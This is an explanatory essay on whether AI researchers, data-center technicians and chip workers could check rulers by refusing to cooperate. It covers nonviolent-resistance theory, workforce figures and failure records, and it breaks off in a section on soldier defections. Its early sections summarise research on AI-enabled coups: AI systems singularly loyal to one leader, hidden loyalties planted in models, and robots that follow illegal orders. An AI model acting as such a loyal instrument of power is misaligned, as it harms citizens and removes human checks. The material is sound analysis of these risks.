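# AI engineers, technicians and infrastructure workers as a check on rulers

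## What is a pillar of support, and why might AI create a new one?

A pillar of support is an organised group whose cooperation a ruler needs to govern, such as the army, the police or the civil service. The term comes from the study of nonviolent resistance. A government can lose control when these groups stop cooperating, because its orders have no effect if enough soldiers refuse to fire and enough clerks refuse to process the forms. A group that can stop a plan by refusing to take part has a veto over it.

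Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do the work of soldiers and clerks, and a government that ran on machines would need their consent less. It would still need people to build, train, operate, repair and secure the machines, and to make the chips inside them. This AI workforce ranges from research scientists at a handful of companies to technicians in data centers. Some writers expect these workers to inherit the power to refuse that soldiers and officials have had. Others doubt that they could use it or would keep it for long.

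### Sharp and Helvey's theory of power

Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent struggle, developed his theory of power at Oxford in the early 1960s. His handbook *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993) introduces it with a Chinese fable. An old man lives on the fruit that his monkeys gather. One night, while he sleeps, the monkeys tear down their stockade, take his stores and leave for the woods for good, and he starves. Sharp concludes that dictators "require the assistance of the people they rule".

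Robert Helvey's *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004) turned the theory into something close to a planning guide. Helvey had spent thirty years as a US Army infantry officer and thought nonviolence was for "draft dodgers" until he heard Sharp say that it was about "seizing political power or denying it to others". He sets out two models, both Sharp's. In the monolithic model, power sits at the top of a pyramid, and the people depend on whoever is there. The occupant may change, but the pyramid stays. In the pluralistic model, the ruler depends on the people, who supply his power in six forms: authority (their belief that he has the right to rule), human resources (the number who cooperate), skills and knowledge, material resources, sanctions (the means to punish), and intangible factors such as religion or a custom of submission. This dependence is clearest in the case of skills. Helvey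 observes that the president of the United States knows little or nothing about maintaining aircraft, collecting taxes or running a communications network. Rulers also depend on others to punish people, since somebody has to make the arrests.

People mostly hand over these things through their jobs and institutions, which is why the theory includes pillars. *Pillars of Support* (Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues, 2007), a chapter from the training course of the Centre for Applied Nonviolent Action and Strategies (CANVAS), gives the standard list of seven: the police, the military, the civil service, the educational system, organised religion, the media and the business community. Each supplies several of the six sources. The police, for instance, bring legal authority, thousands of officers, investigative techniques, weapons and cars, the public's habit of obeying a uniform, and the threat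 of punishment. Helvey's list is longer and includes workers. Neither list has an entry for engineers, though Helvey recalls that a strike by electricians in the Gdansk shipyard set Poland's democracy movement on its way to victory.

Popovic and colleagues note that members of a pillar can carry out orders slowly, badly or only in part instead of openly refusing. Sharp, who lived in Norway while he studied its resistance to German occupation, liked to tell of local police who were ordered to arrest a man and warned his family of the day, hour and minute they would come. But in Sharp's account, as Brian Martin explains in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, grumbling and alienation do not threaten a ruler unless people act on them.

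Helvey acknowledges that people seldom disobey. They obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, or because disobeying seems more trouble than it is worth. He writes that few civil servants can openly oppose the government that pays them until other pillars have clearly weakened. Each group therefore has a reason to wait for another to act first. Rulers can also choose which part of a pillar to rely on. In Burma in 1988 and China in 1989, governments sent in army units from outside the area because they trusted these units more than the local police and militia.

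There is some systematic evidence that the pillars matter. Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling studied four pillars in a random sample of periods when democracies were eroding. According to their abstract in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, noncooperation by people inside the pillars was a particularly successful tactic. But resistance campaigns in these countries succeeded less often than campaigns against outright autocracies.

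### How AI could end the dependence

In the past, a ruler who dismissed disloyal soldiers or officials had to replace them with other people, who could also refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this constraint. Like Sharp, it starts from the premise that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and that this spreads power through society. AI that could do all of this work would make it technically feasible to replace those people with systems "singularly loyal" to one person or a small group.

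They write that human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Their examples include soldiers who refused to help with coups and the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy gave up their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Machines without that reluctance would remove the check. Strikes and civil disobedience could also fail, because AI systems would keep the work going. After a coup, the new ruler could even dispense with the people who had helped him take power.

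Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure, especially in armies and governments, for AI that respects the law, and they do not assume that AI will obey leaders by default. But they worry that leaders have the motive and the standing to push for AI that obeys them instead, that it is hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, and that war or emergency cuts scrutiny short. In one of their scenarios, an army under threat from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025, they considered such systems far beyond the AI of the day.

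*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting. It argues that states have served their people tolerably well largely because they needed them for taxes, labour and recruits, and that this need pushed states towards mass schooling and wider political rights. Security forces also limit a government, because it cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits them from and because their members can refuse orders. Even totalitarian states need people to do this work. AI weakens these limits as ordinary agencies adopt it for ordinary reasons. It is cheaper, it works around the clock, rival states are using it, and a machine under firm control does not build its own power base or challenge its superiors out of conviction.

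Kulveit and colleagues' historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes and tends to answer less to its citizens. Helvey had noticed the same thing about countries with nationalised oil. But the parallel supports only half of the argument, because a government that doesn't need its taxpayers still has to spend some of its oil money on keeping its army loyal. No government has yet been able to do without both taxpayers and a loyal army, so the claim about soldiers and officials rests only on reasoning about incentives.

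### Somebody still has to run the machines

One reply is that AI would only shift a ruler's dependence to different people. A ruler who replaced his infantry with autonomous weapons would still need people to train the software, cool the servers and keep out intruders. Davidson and colleagues partly accept this. They fear a company that could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", and they think hidden loyalties in AI systems would be easiest to plant once the human developers had gone. Both fears imply that human staff act as a check while they remain.

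The idea that a technical minority could hold such a position dates back at least to 1919, when the American economist Thorstein Veblen put it forward in magazine essays, later collected as *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921). Veblen described modern industry as a set of interlocking mechanical processes, each of which works only if the rest do. He argued that engineers understood these processes and that owners and financiers no longer did. In the chapter *The Captains of Finance and the Engineers*, he called the engineers the "General Staff" of industry, without whose constant attention the equipment would be "just so much junk". He wrote that a general strike of these specialists would involve a minute fraction of one per cent of the population and would swiftly bring down the old order.

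The book's last chapter, *A Memorandum on a Practicable Soviet of Technicians*, argues that Americans had no cause to fear or hope for a revolution, though readers have often taken Veblen's argument for a forecast of one. Veblen still held that technicians could cripple the country's industry within a few weeks. To replace the owners, they would also need a plan, the agreement of several thousand specialists scattered across the country, the active support of transport and factory workers, and at least the tolerance of the public. They had none of these. They were "fairly contented subalterns" whom the owners could hire and fire, and they dealt with their employers one at a time. Veblen used the word "veto" for the owners' power to stop the engineers' work at will.

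The claim has come back with AI. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, proposes that the staff of the leading AI laboratories "may be the most powerful workforce in modern history". Its author, a venture capitalist who has backed AI companies for more than a decade, thanks the team at the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, and so appears to be Roy Bahat. According to Brookings' profile, Bahat heads the firm, is a nonresident senior fellow at Brookings, and chairs a group of business leaders interested in new relations with organised labour.

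He argues that AI workers have influence because their skills are scarce and in demand. Thousands of people could fill most jobs at an ordinary software company, but an experienced AI technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Although that number has grown, standout researchers still earn $5 million a year or more. A laboratory that loses its staff may not survive, so its managers have to listen to them. He cites employees who objected to military contracts, and others who threatened to leave en masse and so brought back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

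Bahat also acknowledges limits to employees' influence. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Executives control training budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and when people resign in protest, others replace them, "often with similar ideas". Much of his evidence is anecdotal, including the figure of 100 and the remark that laboratory executives agree with him in private. He writes about influence over companies, mainly over how safe their products are, and doesn't address whether the same people could frustrate a government.

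### What a veto requires

For a group to hold a veto over a ruler or an employer, five things have to be true.

1. The ruler needs the work that the group does.
2. He cannot find other people or machines to do it before its absence hurts him.
3. The members know what their work is for.
4. They can act together.
5. Enough of them are willing to bear the cost of refusing.

The Saturday Night Massacre illustrates the second condition. Two officials refused to dismiss the prosecutor, and the next in line did it the same evening. The third condition is easy to overlook because a soldier facing a crowd meets it automatically. But an engineer who makes a general-purpose model a little more accurate may have no idea whether it will be used to draft letters or choose targets. Veblen's technicians were needed and hard to replace, but they had no organisation and no wish to fight.

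*The Power Resources Approach* (Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of worker power, here called positional and organisational. Positional power comes from workers' place in the economy, and organisational power comes from combining in unions or other lasting bodies. Workers have one form of positional power, workplace bargaining power, if a stoppage would halt far more than their own jobs, as in a tightly linked production line. They have the other, marketplace bargaining power, if their skills are scarce and they can easily leave. Veblen relied on workplace power and Bahat relies on marketplace power. The difference matters for a veto, because an engineer who moves to a rival company costs the old employer money without necessarily stopping anything. Employers can weaken positional power by moving production or reorganising the work. Organisational power takes longer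 to build, since it requires money, officers and members who will turn out when asked.

Scholars disagree about how far a strong position can substitute for organisation. The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure position on its own in *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983). He used Italy's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how much a strike in one would disrupt the rest. According to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*, workers in the more disruptive positions had somewhat better wages but were hardly more inclined to strike, perhaps because the threat of a strike was enough.

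The historian John Womack has urged unions to concentrate on workers at choke points, and treats organisational power as largely a by-product of position. But he accepts that such workers cannot use their position without collective organisation, as Catalyst's *How Can Workers Organize Against Capital Today?* (2023) points out in his defence. *No Magic Bullet* (Fox-Hodess, 2023) gives position less weight than Womack does. Dockworkers everywhere sit at a choke point of world trade, yet Colombia's national dockworkers' union collapsed overnight when the government privatised the ports in the early 1990s, and three decades later the country's dockworkers were still struggling for recognition. Portuguese dockworkers, who had built a coalition that included the unemployed, fought off an attempt to open their labour pools to non-union competition.

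Her explanation is that a stoppage at a choke point hurts other workers and many businesses at once, so the state steps in, especially when the public has lost sympathy with the strikers. The workers best placed to cause disruption may therefore be the most politically vulnerable. Veblen suspected this of his engineers, writing that most Americans saw them as "over-specialized cranks" whom only sensible businessmen could keep in check.

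## How many people does it take to build and run frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that make them. About 20,000 people work at six of the leading developers. Perhaps 100 to 1,300 of them form the core that designs and carries out a large training run. The companies that supply the chips and the chipmaking machines employ well over 200,000 people, though most of that work is unrelated to AI. All these figures are rough because they come from different years and the companies count their staff differently.

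### The frontier companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented headcount because it had to disclose the figure when it filed to sell shares to the public. The filing lists 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), up from about 940 at the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*).

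Figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are less certain. It had about 4,500 staff in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026). The Financial Times got both numbers from two unnamed people. Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI*, on the news site The Information, still gave 4,500 in July, though the company had presumably hired many more by then.

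Outside counts of such companies can easily be months old. Palazzolo's chart showed Anthropic with around 3,000 employees in May 2026. If that was right, Anthropic hired about 500 people a month from then until its September count, two and a half times its average rate since the end of 2024.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI division, had around 6,000 staff according to press reports in 2025. Meta's AI division, Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 after it cut about 600 jobs in October 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 1,000 people labelling and writing training data, not counting its engineers, after it dismissed at least 500 others in September 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap models startled investors in early 2025, had about 200 employees at the time.

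*AI companies*, a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, warns about such comparisons because many OpenAI employees do support work, while Google may not count the people who do the same work for DeepMind as AI staff. Companies also differ in what they outsource. Epoch AI tries to count full-time, permanent staff, so the total of 20,000 excludes part-time data contractors, including many of the people who label data and rate the models' answers.

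Frontier AI companies also employ many people who do not build models. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classifies the jobs that these companies were advertising in early March 2026.

| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 12% | 7% |
| Sales and related work | 31% | 28% |
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |

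Sales was the largest category of openings at both companies. It includes many jobs with "engineer" in the title, such as "forward deployed engineer". Technical jobs like these, which help customers adopt AI, made up 11% of openings at Anthropic and 17% at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and only about 50 in research.

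Denain and Hutcheson caution that job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, and that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Researchers probably make up a larger share of existing staff than of advertised jobs, because the shift towards sales is recent. If Anthropic's staff did match its openings, about 640 of its 5,300 employees would be researchers and about 1,650 would work in sales. The remaining 3,000 would include the engineers who build and run its systems, along with lawyers, recruiters and accountants.

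### The core that trains a model

A training run is the computation that produces a model. It may use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The team chooses the model's design and size, prepares the data, writes the software that divides the work among the chips, and watches for failing hardware and numerical errors.

The credits in the companies' technical reports give one way to estimate the size of this team. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023), which is unusually specific, credits about 280 people but names fewer than 20 as core contributors to pretraining, the main stage of training. Most of them led one part of the work, such as optimisation, hardware correctness or uptime. The report lists about 20 people separately under the heading "training run babysitting".

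Other companies count contributors differently. Meta's paper on Llama 3 (2024) lists more than 200 core contributors, who each worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project. Counting people who worked on it for at least a fifth of the project, the total is more than 500. DeepSeek credited about 200 people for its V3 model in December 2024, roughly 150 of them in research and engineering. The rest labelled data or worked on business and compliance. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) has more than 3,000 authors, more than half of DeepMind's reported staff.

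An author list usually overcounts the core team because it also credits people who tested the model for safety, built products on it or gave legal advice. But it can also omit people the training run depends on, such as engineers at the chip supplier and the cloud provider and the technicians who replace broken machines during training, because companies mostly credit their own employees.

People in the field give much smaller numbers. Bahat's source guessed there were perhaps 100 worldwide. In a discussion OpenAI published in April 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. He then asked how small a team could retrain the older GPT-4. Alex Paino, who had worked on both models, thought five to ten people could do it.

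Paino's ten people would be repeating something OpenAI already knew how to do, with software that hundreds of colleagues had written, so his answer doesn't mean that ten people can build a frontier model. The estimate of 100 is closer to the number of people who lead such projects. If each of the six companies had about 20 leaders, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, the total would be 120. With 150 to 220 people at each company, as at DeepSeek and Meta, the total would be 900 to 1,300.

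The smaller figure counts the people whose departure would affect a company most. The larger one is probably more relevant to whether staff could exercise a veto, because a company that lost its 20 leaders would look first for replacements among the colleagues who had worked beside them.

### Security teams

Security staff control who can use the company's systems and protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to copy the model. Anthropic said in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees worked in areas related to security and that it expected the share to rise. At its 2026 size, 8% would be a little over 400 people. Other companies' shares may be quite different, so this figure is a poor basis for an industry-wide estimate.

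These people are easy to confuse with safety researchers, who study whether the models behave well. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the industry's safety staff "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which would be a few hundred people.

### Data centers

Most of the people who keep the computers running do not work for the AI companies. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic job ads for a mechanical engineer to direct outside firms' cooling designs and for lawyers to negotiate data-center contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing from cloud companies. But some developers are hiring their own operators. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* includes a DeepSeek ad for a data-center operations job in Inner Mongolia.

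A finished data center needs few people to replace failed servers and cables, maintain the power and cooling equipment, and guard the site. Building one takes many more, as forecasts for three large AI sites in the United States show.

| Site | Construction workers | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana (announced December 2024) | 5,000 at the peak | 500 or more |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (September 2025) | 3,000 at the peak | about 500, rising to 800 with a second data center |
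| OpenAI and partners, Abilene, Texas (Wall Street Journal, February 2025) | 1,500 at the time | about 100 |

Building each site required 6 to 15 times as many people as its backers expected to employ there afterwards. Meta planned more than two gigawatts of capacity in Louisiana, with about one permanent job for every four megawatts. At that rate, ten gigawatts of data centers, which would draw more power than New York City usually does, would employ about 2,500 people.

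These figures are promises made before the sites opened. Companies and local officials have reason to set them high, since jobs help to justify tax breaks. But the figures may leave out contractors who do repairs, and they do not cover the staff of the power stations and grid that supply the sites. Data-center skills are also used outside AI. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-center operators, forecast that the whole industry would need about 2.3 million people worldwide by 2025, from designers to operators. An AI company that lost its technicians could recruit from this much larger group, although not all of them would know its equipment.

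### Chips and the machines that make them

Supplying the chips takes far more people than building and running the models. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, had about 84,000 employees at the end of 2024. Samsung's chip division had more than 70,000. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, had about 32,000 in South Korea. Nvidia, which designs most AI processors but has other companies manufacture them, had about 36,000 in early 2025.

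ASML, in the Netherlands, had about 44,000 employees. It is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It buys parts from some 5,000 suppliers and has only one source for a few of these parts. The machines' mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, whose semiconductor division has about 8,000 employees.

Only some of these people work on AI. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said AI processors brought in a mid-teens percentage of the company's revenue in 2024. If the same share of its staff worked on AI, that would be about 12,000 or 13,000 people. The share has surely grown since then. Dividing the staff this way is also somewhat artificial, because the same factories, and often the same machines, make processors for phones and for data centers.

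### How this compares with an army

This table puts the layers together, with two traditional pillars of support for scale.

| Group | People | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | about 4,500; 8,000 planned for the end of 2026 | March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | about 6,000 | 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 | October 2025 |
| xAI | about 1,000 data workers, plus engineers | September 2025 |
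| DeepSeek | about 200 | early 2025 |
| Core training teams, all six companies | 100 to 1,300 (estimate) | credits from 2023 and 2024 |
| Security staff, Anthropic only | about 400 (estimate) | 2024 share, 2026 headcount |
| Permanent staff at one large AI data center | 100 to 800 | forecasts from 2024 and 2025 |
| TSMC | about 84,000 | end of 2024 |
| Samsung chip division | more than 70,000 | about 2024 |
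| SK Hynix, South Korea | about 32,000 | end of 2024 |
| Nvidia | about 36,000 | early 2025 |
| ASML | about 44,000 | end of 2024 |
| US armed forces, active duty | about 1.3 million | 2025 |
| US federal civilian employees | more than 2 million | 2025 |

The six AI companies together employ fewer people than the New York City police, which has about 34,000 officers. Adding everyone at the chip companies, ASML and Zeiss's semiconductor division brings the total to just under 300,000, less than a quarter of the active US armed forces. This overstates the AI workforce, because it includes all staff, even those in sales and catering, at companies that mostly make chips for other things.

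The core training teams are smaller still, estimated to be between the size of a single infantry company and that of a large battalion or two. Together, the leading AI developers employ perhaps as many researchers and engineers as Veblen's stoppage would have needed, and a large share of them are around San Francisco Bay.

A group this small should be able to agree more easily than an army. But when an army starts to disobey, a ruler may have to replace hundreds of thousands of people, while an AI company that lost its whole core team would have to replace a few hundred at most.

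## What would stop if these workers refused, and how soon?

A soldier can refuse at the moment of the order, and his rifle then does not fire. Most AI workers never get that chance, because by the time a ruler uses an AI system, researchers have designed it, engineers have trained and installed it, and a factory has shipped the chips. These workers can refuse only earlier, and whatever they have already delivered keeps working without them.

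Refusing early has some advantages. A civilian engineer who resigns does not face a court martial, and may have months to talk to colleagues, while a soldier has seconds. But the engineer has to object to a use that may not exist yet, perhaps by a ruler who has not yet taken power.

### Running time and replacement time

Running time is how long a system keeps doing its job after a group of workers stops working. Replacement time is how long it takes to restore that group's work with other people or machines. A refusal hurts an employer or a ruler only if the running time is shorter than the replacement time, and the harm lasts for the difference between them. If a system can run for 30 days without its staff and substitutes need 45 days to take over, it fails or works badly for 15 days. If the substitutes need only 20 days, the system keeps running without interruption.

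A soldier's work stops as soon as he refuses to do it, so his refusal always has some effect, even if it lasts only until his officer finds someone else. In the Saturday Night Massacre, two Justice Department officials' refusals delayed the firing of the special prosecutor by an evening. AI workers start at a disadvantage because their systems may keep running for months or years after they refuse.

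Employers can keep systems running longer without these workers, and replace them sooner, by storing spare parts, teaching managers the work or keeping a second supplier ready. They can also start looking for replacements as soon as they learn of a planned refusal, so staff who threaten to leave in three months give the company three months to prepare.

The running times below are estimates. Those for training engineers and technicians draw on published failure records, and the others rest mostly on reasoning.

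| Role | What stops | What carries on | Likely running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Work on the next model | Every finished model | Months against rivals with newer models, otherwise years |
| Training engineer | The current training run, at the first fault that software cannot fix | Finished models and saved copies of the unfinished one | Hours to weeks |
| Deployment engineer | New installations and fixes | Installations that already work | Weeks to months, or zero if the installation is unfinished |
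| Security staff | Watching for intruders, closing security holes, managing access | Everything, at growing risk | Days to months |
| Data-center technician | Repairs | Servers and cooling that have not broken | Minutes after a cooling failure, weeks or months for ordinary repairs |
| Chip worker | The supply of new chips | Chips already installed | Years |

### Training runs

The thousands of GPUs in a training run, the processors that do most AI computing, work in step, so one broken part can stop them all. Engineers limit the loss by regularly saving a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, and restarting from the latest one. A stoppage therefore delays training but seldom destroys the work.

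Software now handles most of these failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Only three interruptions required significant manual intervention, on average one every 18 days.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from a larger Meta run, which had 678 interruptions on about 32,000 GPUs. Automation dealt with many of them, but 37 were difficult numerical faults, in which values in the model became meaningless or went wrong without triggering an error. Engineers often had to investigate these by hand, which took from several hours to several days. In one case the error lay in 32 neighbouring values out of two trillion.

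The paper reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, with the usual eight GPUs per server, the 678 interruptions would have occurred over about 74 days, with a numerical fault every two days. But the engineers traced all 37 numerical faults to seven machines, so separate problems arose only about every ten days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that silent errors occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. These figures measure slightly different things, but together they suggest that an unattended run at a well-equipped company would last one to three weeks, on average, before it needed an expert.

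Smaller operators depend more on their staff. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a South Korean cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Automatic restarts got training going again in only 4 of 12 cases. Most of the others failed because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix, and in one case the software tried 30 times in a row. People carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries. Their median time was 3.3 hours, but some recoveries took much longer, up to 53 hours, because the failure came at night or on a weekend. Those delays are the closest evidence in these records of what happens when the staff are away. The sample is small, and Lablup develops the restart software.

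Restarting also works only while there are enough healthy machines. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the share was 73%. When the hardware has failed, the job needs a spare machine. Lablup's job used 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, so a fourth broken server would have stopped it until someone repaired a server or changed the job.

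Larger clusters push companies to automate further, whether or not they worry about strikes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and, if each restart took 10 minutes, would do useful work only 44% of the time. Restarting only the affected part while the rest continued raised this to 80%. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance kept a 9,600-GPU system training productively 97% of the time over three months, despite 38,236 explicit failures. That is more than 400 a day, too many for any shift of technicians to handle one by one.

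The recovery software that engineers wrote keeps working if they leave. A walkout during a training run would therefore hurt a company most if it included the few people who can diagnose rare, difficult faults, though their colleagues might replace them within days.

### Data centers

Data-center engineers already have a version of running time for cooling. They call it ride-through time, the worst-case interval between losing cooling and losing the computers. Many AI servers now use liquid cooling, which leaves less of it. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, estimate how long servers have once the coolant pumps lose power:

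- seconds in the common design, where liquid flows through metal plates on the chips
- about 30 to 60 seconds where the liquid boils on those plates
- minutes where the servers sit in a tank of liquid

They add that most data centers have battery backup for the computers but not for the cooling, which stays off until the generators start. That can take up to a minute.

None of this happens just because the technicians go home, since the pumps keep running and the generators start automatically. Staff are needed when something breaks and the automatic controls can't cope, or when a job requires human judgement.

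An outage in Aurora, Illinois, in November 2025 shows how much can depend on these workers. The data center there, owned by CyrusOne, houses the computers of CME Group, a large operator of financial exchanges. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors did not follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The cooling system overloaded and trading stopped for more than 10 hours. According to Bloomberg reporting in Carrier Management (2025), the mistake came the day before the outage, and the first attempts at repair made matters worse. The site was about twenty years old and had no automation that could override a human error. CME had a backup data center near New York but chose not to switch to it.

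This was a mistake by people who had turned up for work, so it is only indirect evidence about a walkout, but it shows that unskilled substitutes could be worse than none. CyrusOne has also outsourced the running of its facilities at roughly 50 sites to one firm, Jones Lang LaSalle. Such a contractor could send replacements from its other sites, although a dispute with its own staff could spread to every site it runs.

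Software also sometimes needs people to repair it. An hours-long outage at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, took down thousands of sites and applications. According to BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete*, it began with an empty address record that should have repaired itself, but people had to fix it.

AI may add to the repair work, since training makes power demand fluctuate. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3, and Fortune (2026) reports that volatile demand is now damaging data centers. But employers are also trying to reduce their need for technicians. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) describes robots Meta is testing to swap network cables, restart servers and reseat hardware. According to the technology site tbreak, the robots are still slower than technicians and need people to open doors for them.

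As an invented example, suppose a data center has 10,000 servers in use and 500 installed spares, and 3% of servers break each month, or about ten a day. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's reported hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI systems. If every technician stopped work, the spares would run out after 50 days, and the site would lose a tenth of its capacity about 100 days after that. An owner who could hire contractors within 30 days would lose almost no capacity.

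Now suppose that the cooling also develops a serious fault every 30 days on average, and that someone has to fix it within the hour. How long the system runs then depends on when the first fault comes. If faults arrive at random, the chance that one comes before the substitutes do is 1 − e^(−r/30), where r is the number of days it takes to bring in substitutes. That is 6% if they take two days, 37% if they take two weeks and 63% if they take a month. The owner would most urgently need to keep the few people who understand the cooling plant, and a refusal that didn't include them would probably fail.

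A refusal by chip workers would take the longest to have an effect. At IBM's failure rates, half of all servers would still be working after 14 to 34 months even if nobody could repair or replace the broken ones. Replacing the chip industry's workers and machines could take even longer, so a complete refusal might still have an effect, but only years later, and a government that saw it coming could stockpile chips.

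### When the customer holds the model

A finished model still works after its makers leave, but their control over it depends on where it runs. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, on computers that the maker owns or rents. Staff there can look for abuse, change the model or close an account, and a refusal can take effect within minutes. This puts AI company staff close to the soldier's position. But the decision usually belongs to executives, and an engineer who cut off a customer without permission would be closer to committing sabotage than refusing.

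This changes when a customer runs its own copy of a model on a network with no outside connection. Military and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to want this, and Google has a classified contract with the Pentagon. The maker cannot alter or withdraw the copy, or see what the customer asks it to do, so its staff may never learn of a use they would object to. If they refused to work, the model would keep running for as long as the customer could keep its computers working, rather than for minutes.

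The makers' one way to refuse at the moment of the order is to train the model beforehand to decline certain requests. But a customer with the weights and skilled staff can retrain the model to comply. The maker could also write the software to stop working unless it is regularly renewed. This happened by accident on Lablup's cluster, where a job could not restart for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. But an army would have good reason to reject a system that its supplier could let expire during a war.

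The customer still needs people to install the model, repair the servers and keep intruders out. They may be soldiers or contractors with security clearances, and their refusal would then matter most. Deployment engineers are in the strongest position before the system works, because the customer has nothing running yet and they are likely to know who the customer is. Once it works, they can withhold only fixes and improvements. If security staff leave, the system keeps running, but the risk grows that someone will steal the model or tamper with it. A ruler in a hurry may accept that risk.

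### Why updates still matter

Even an isolated model becomes less useful over time as rivals train better ones, attackers find its weaknesses, and its knowledge goes out of date. Every update gives the people who make it another chance to refuse.

In a second example, also with invented numbers, suppose a core team of 150 people leaves an AI company on the day it releases a model, and customers will start switching to rivals if no successor appears within six months. The company needs three months to assemble a new team from other staff and outside hires, and the new team needs nine more to learn the work and train a successor. The running time is six months and the replacement time is twelve, so the company loses customers for six months. If only 30 of the 150 had left, the others might have finished the successor by the sixth month, and the refusal would have done the company little harm.

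For a government, the effect of a walkout depends on whom it wants to use the model against. If it faces a foreign army whose models keep improving, six months may be about right. If it uses the model to read its own citizens' messages, they have no better model to counter it. They would change how they write and hide things, but a model that can do the job when it is delivered might still do it adequately five years later. A walkout could therefore have little effect on the government even if it crippled the company.

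A government can also change suppliers. If it could install another company's model in two months, it would not have to wait twelve months for this one to recover, and the team's refusal would stop the government only if the other suppliers' staff refused too.

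## What happened when other small groups of skilled workers refused?

Some workers in other fields have won against employers and rulers who could wait them out or replace them. Researchers have studied refusals by soldiers and police most closely, so those cases give a baseline for what a group that rulers depend on can do when it stops cooperating.

### Soldiers and police

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns reached their goal 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%. The paper defines defection as a large-scale, systematic failure by security forces to carry out the government's orders, which excludes routine individual desertion. It estimates that defection made a nonviolent campaign 46 times more likely to succeed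 but made no significant difference in violent campaigns.

The factor of 46 multiplies the ratio of successes to failures, not the chance of success. If a type of campaign succeeds once for every nine failures, a 10% chance, defection would raise that to about five successes for every failure, or 84%. An even chance would rise to about 98%. The estimate rests on only 94 nonviolent campaigns. Defections occurred in 52% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded, so nearly half succeeded without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants and other civilians may change sides even when soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

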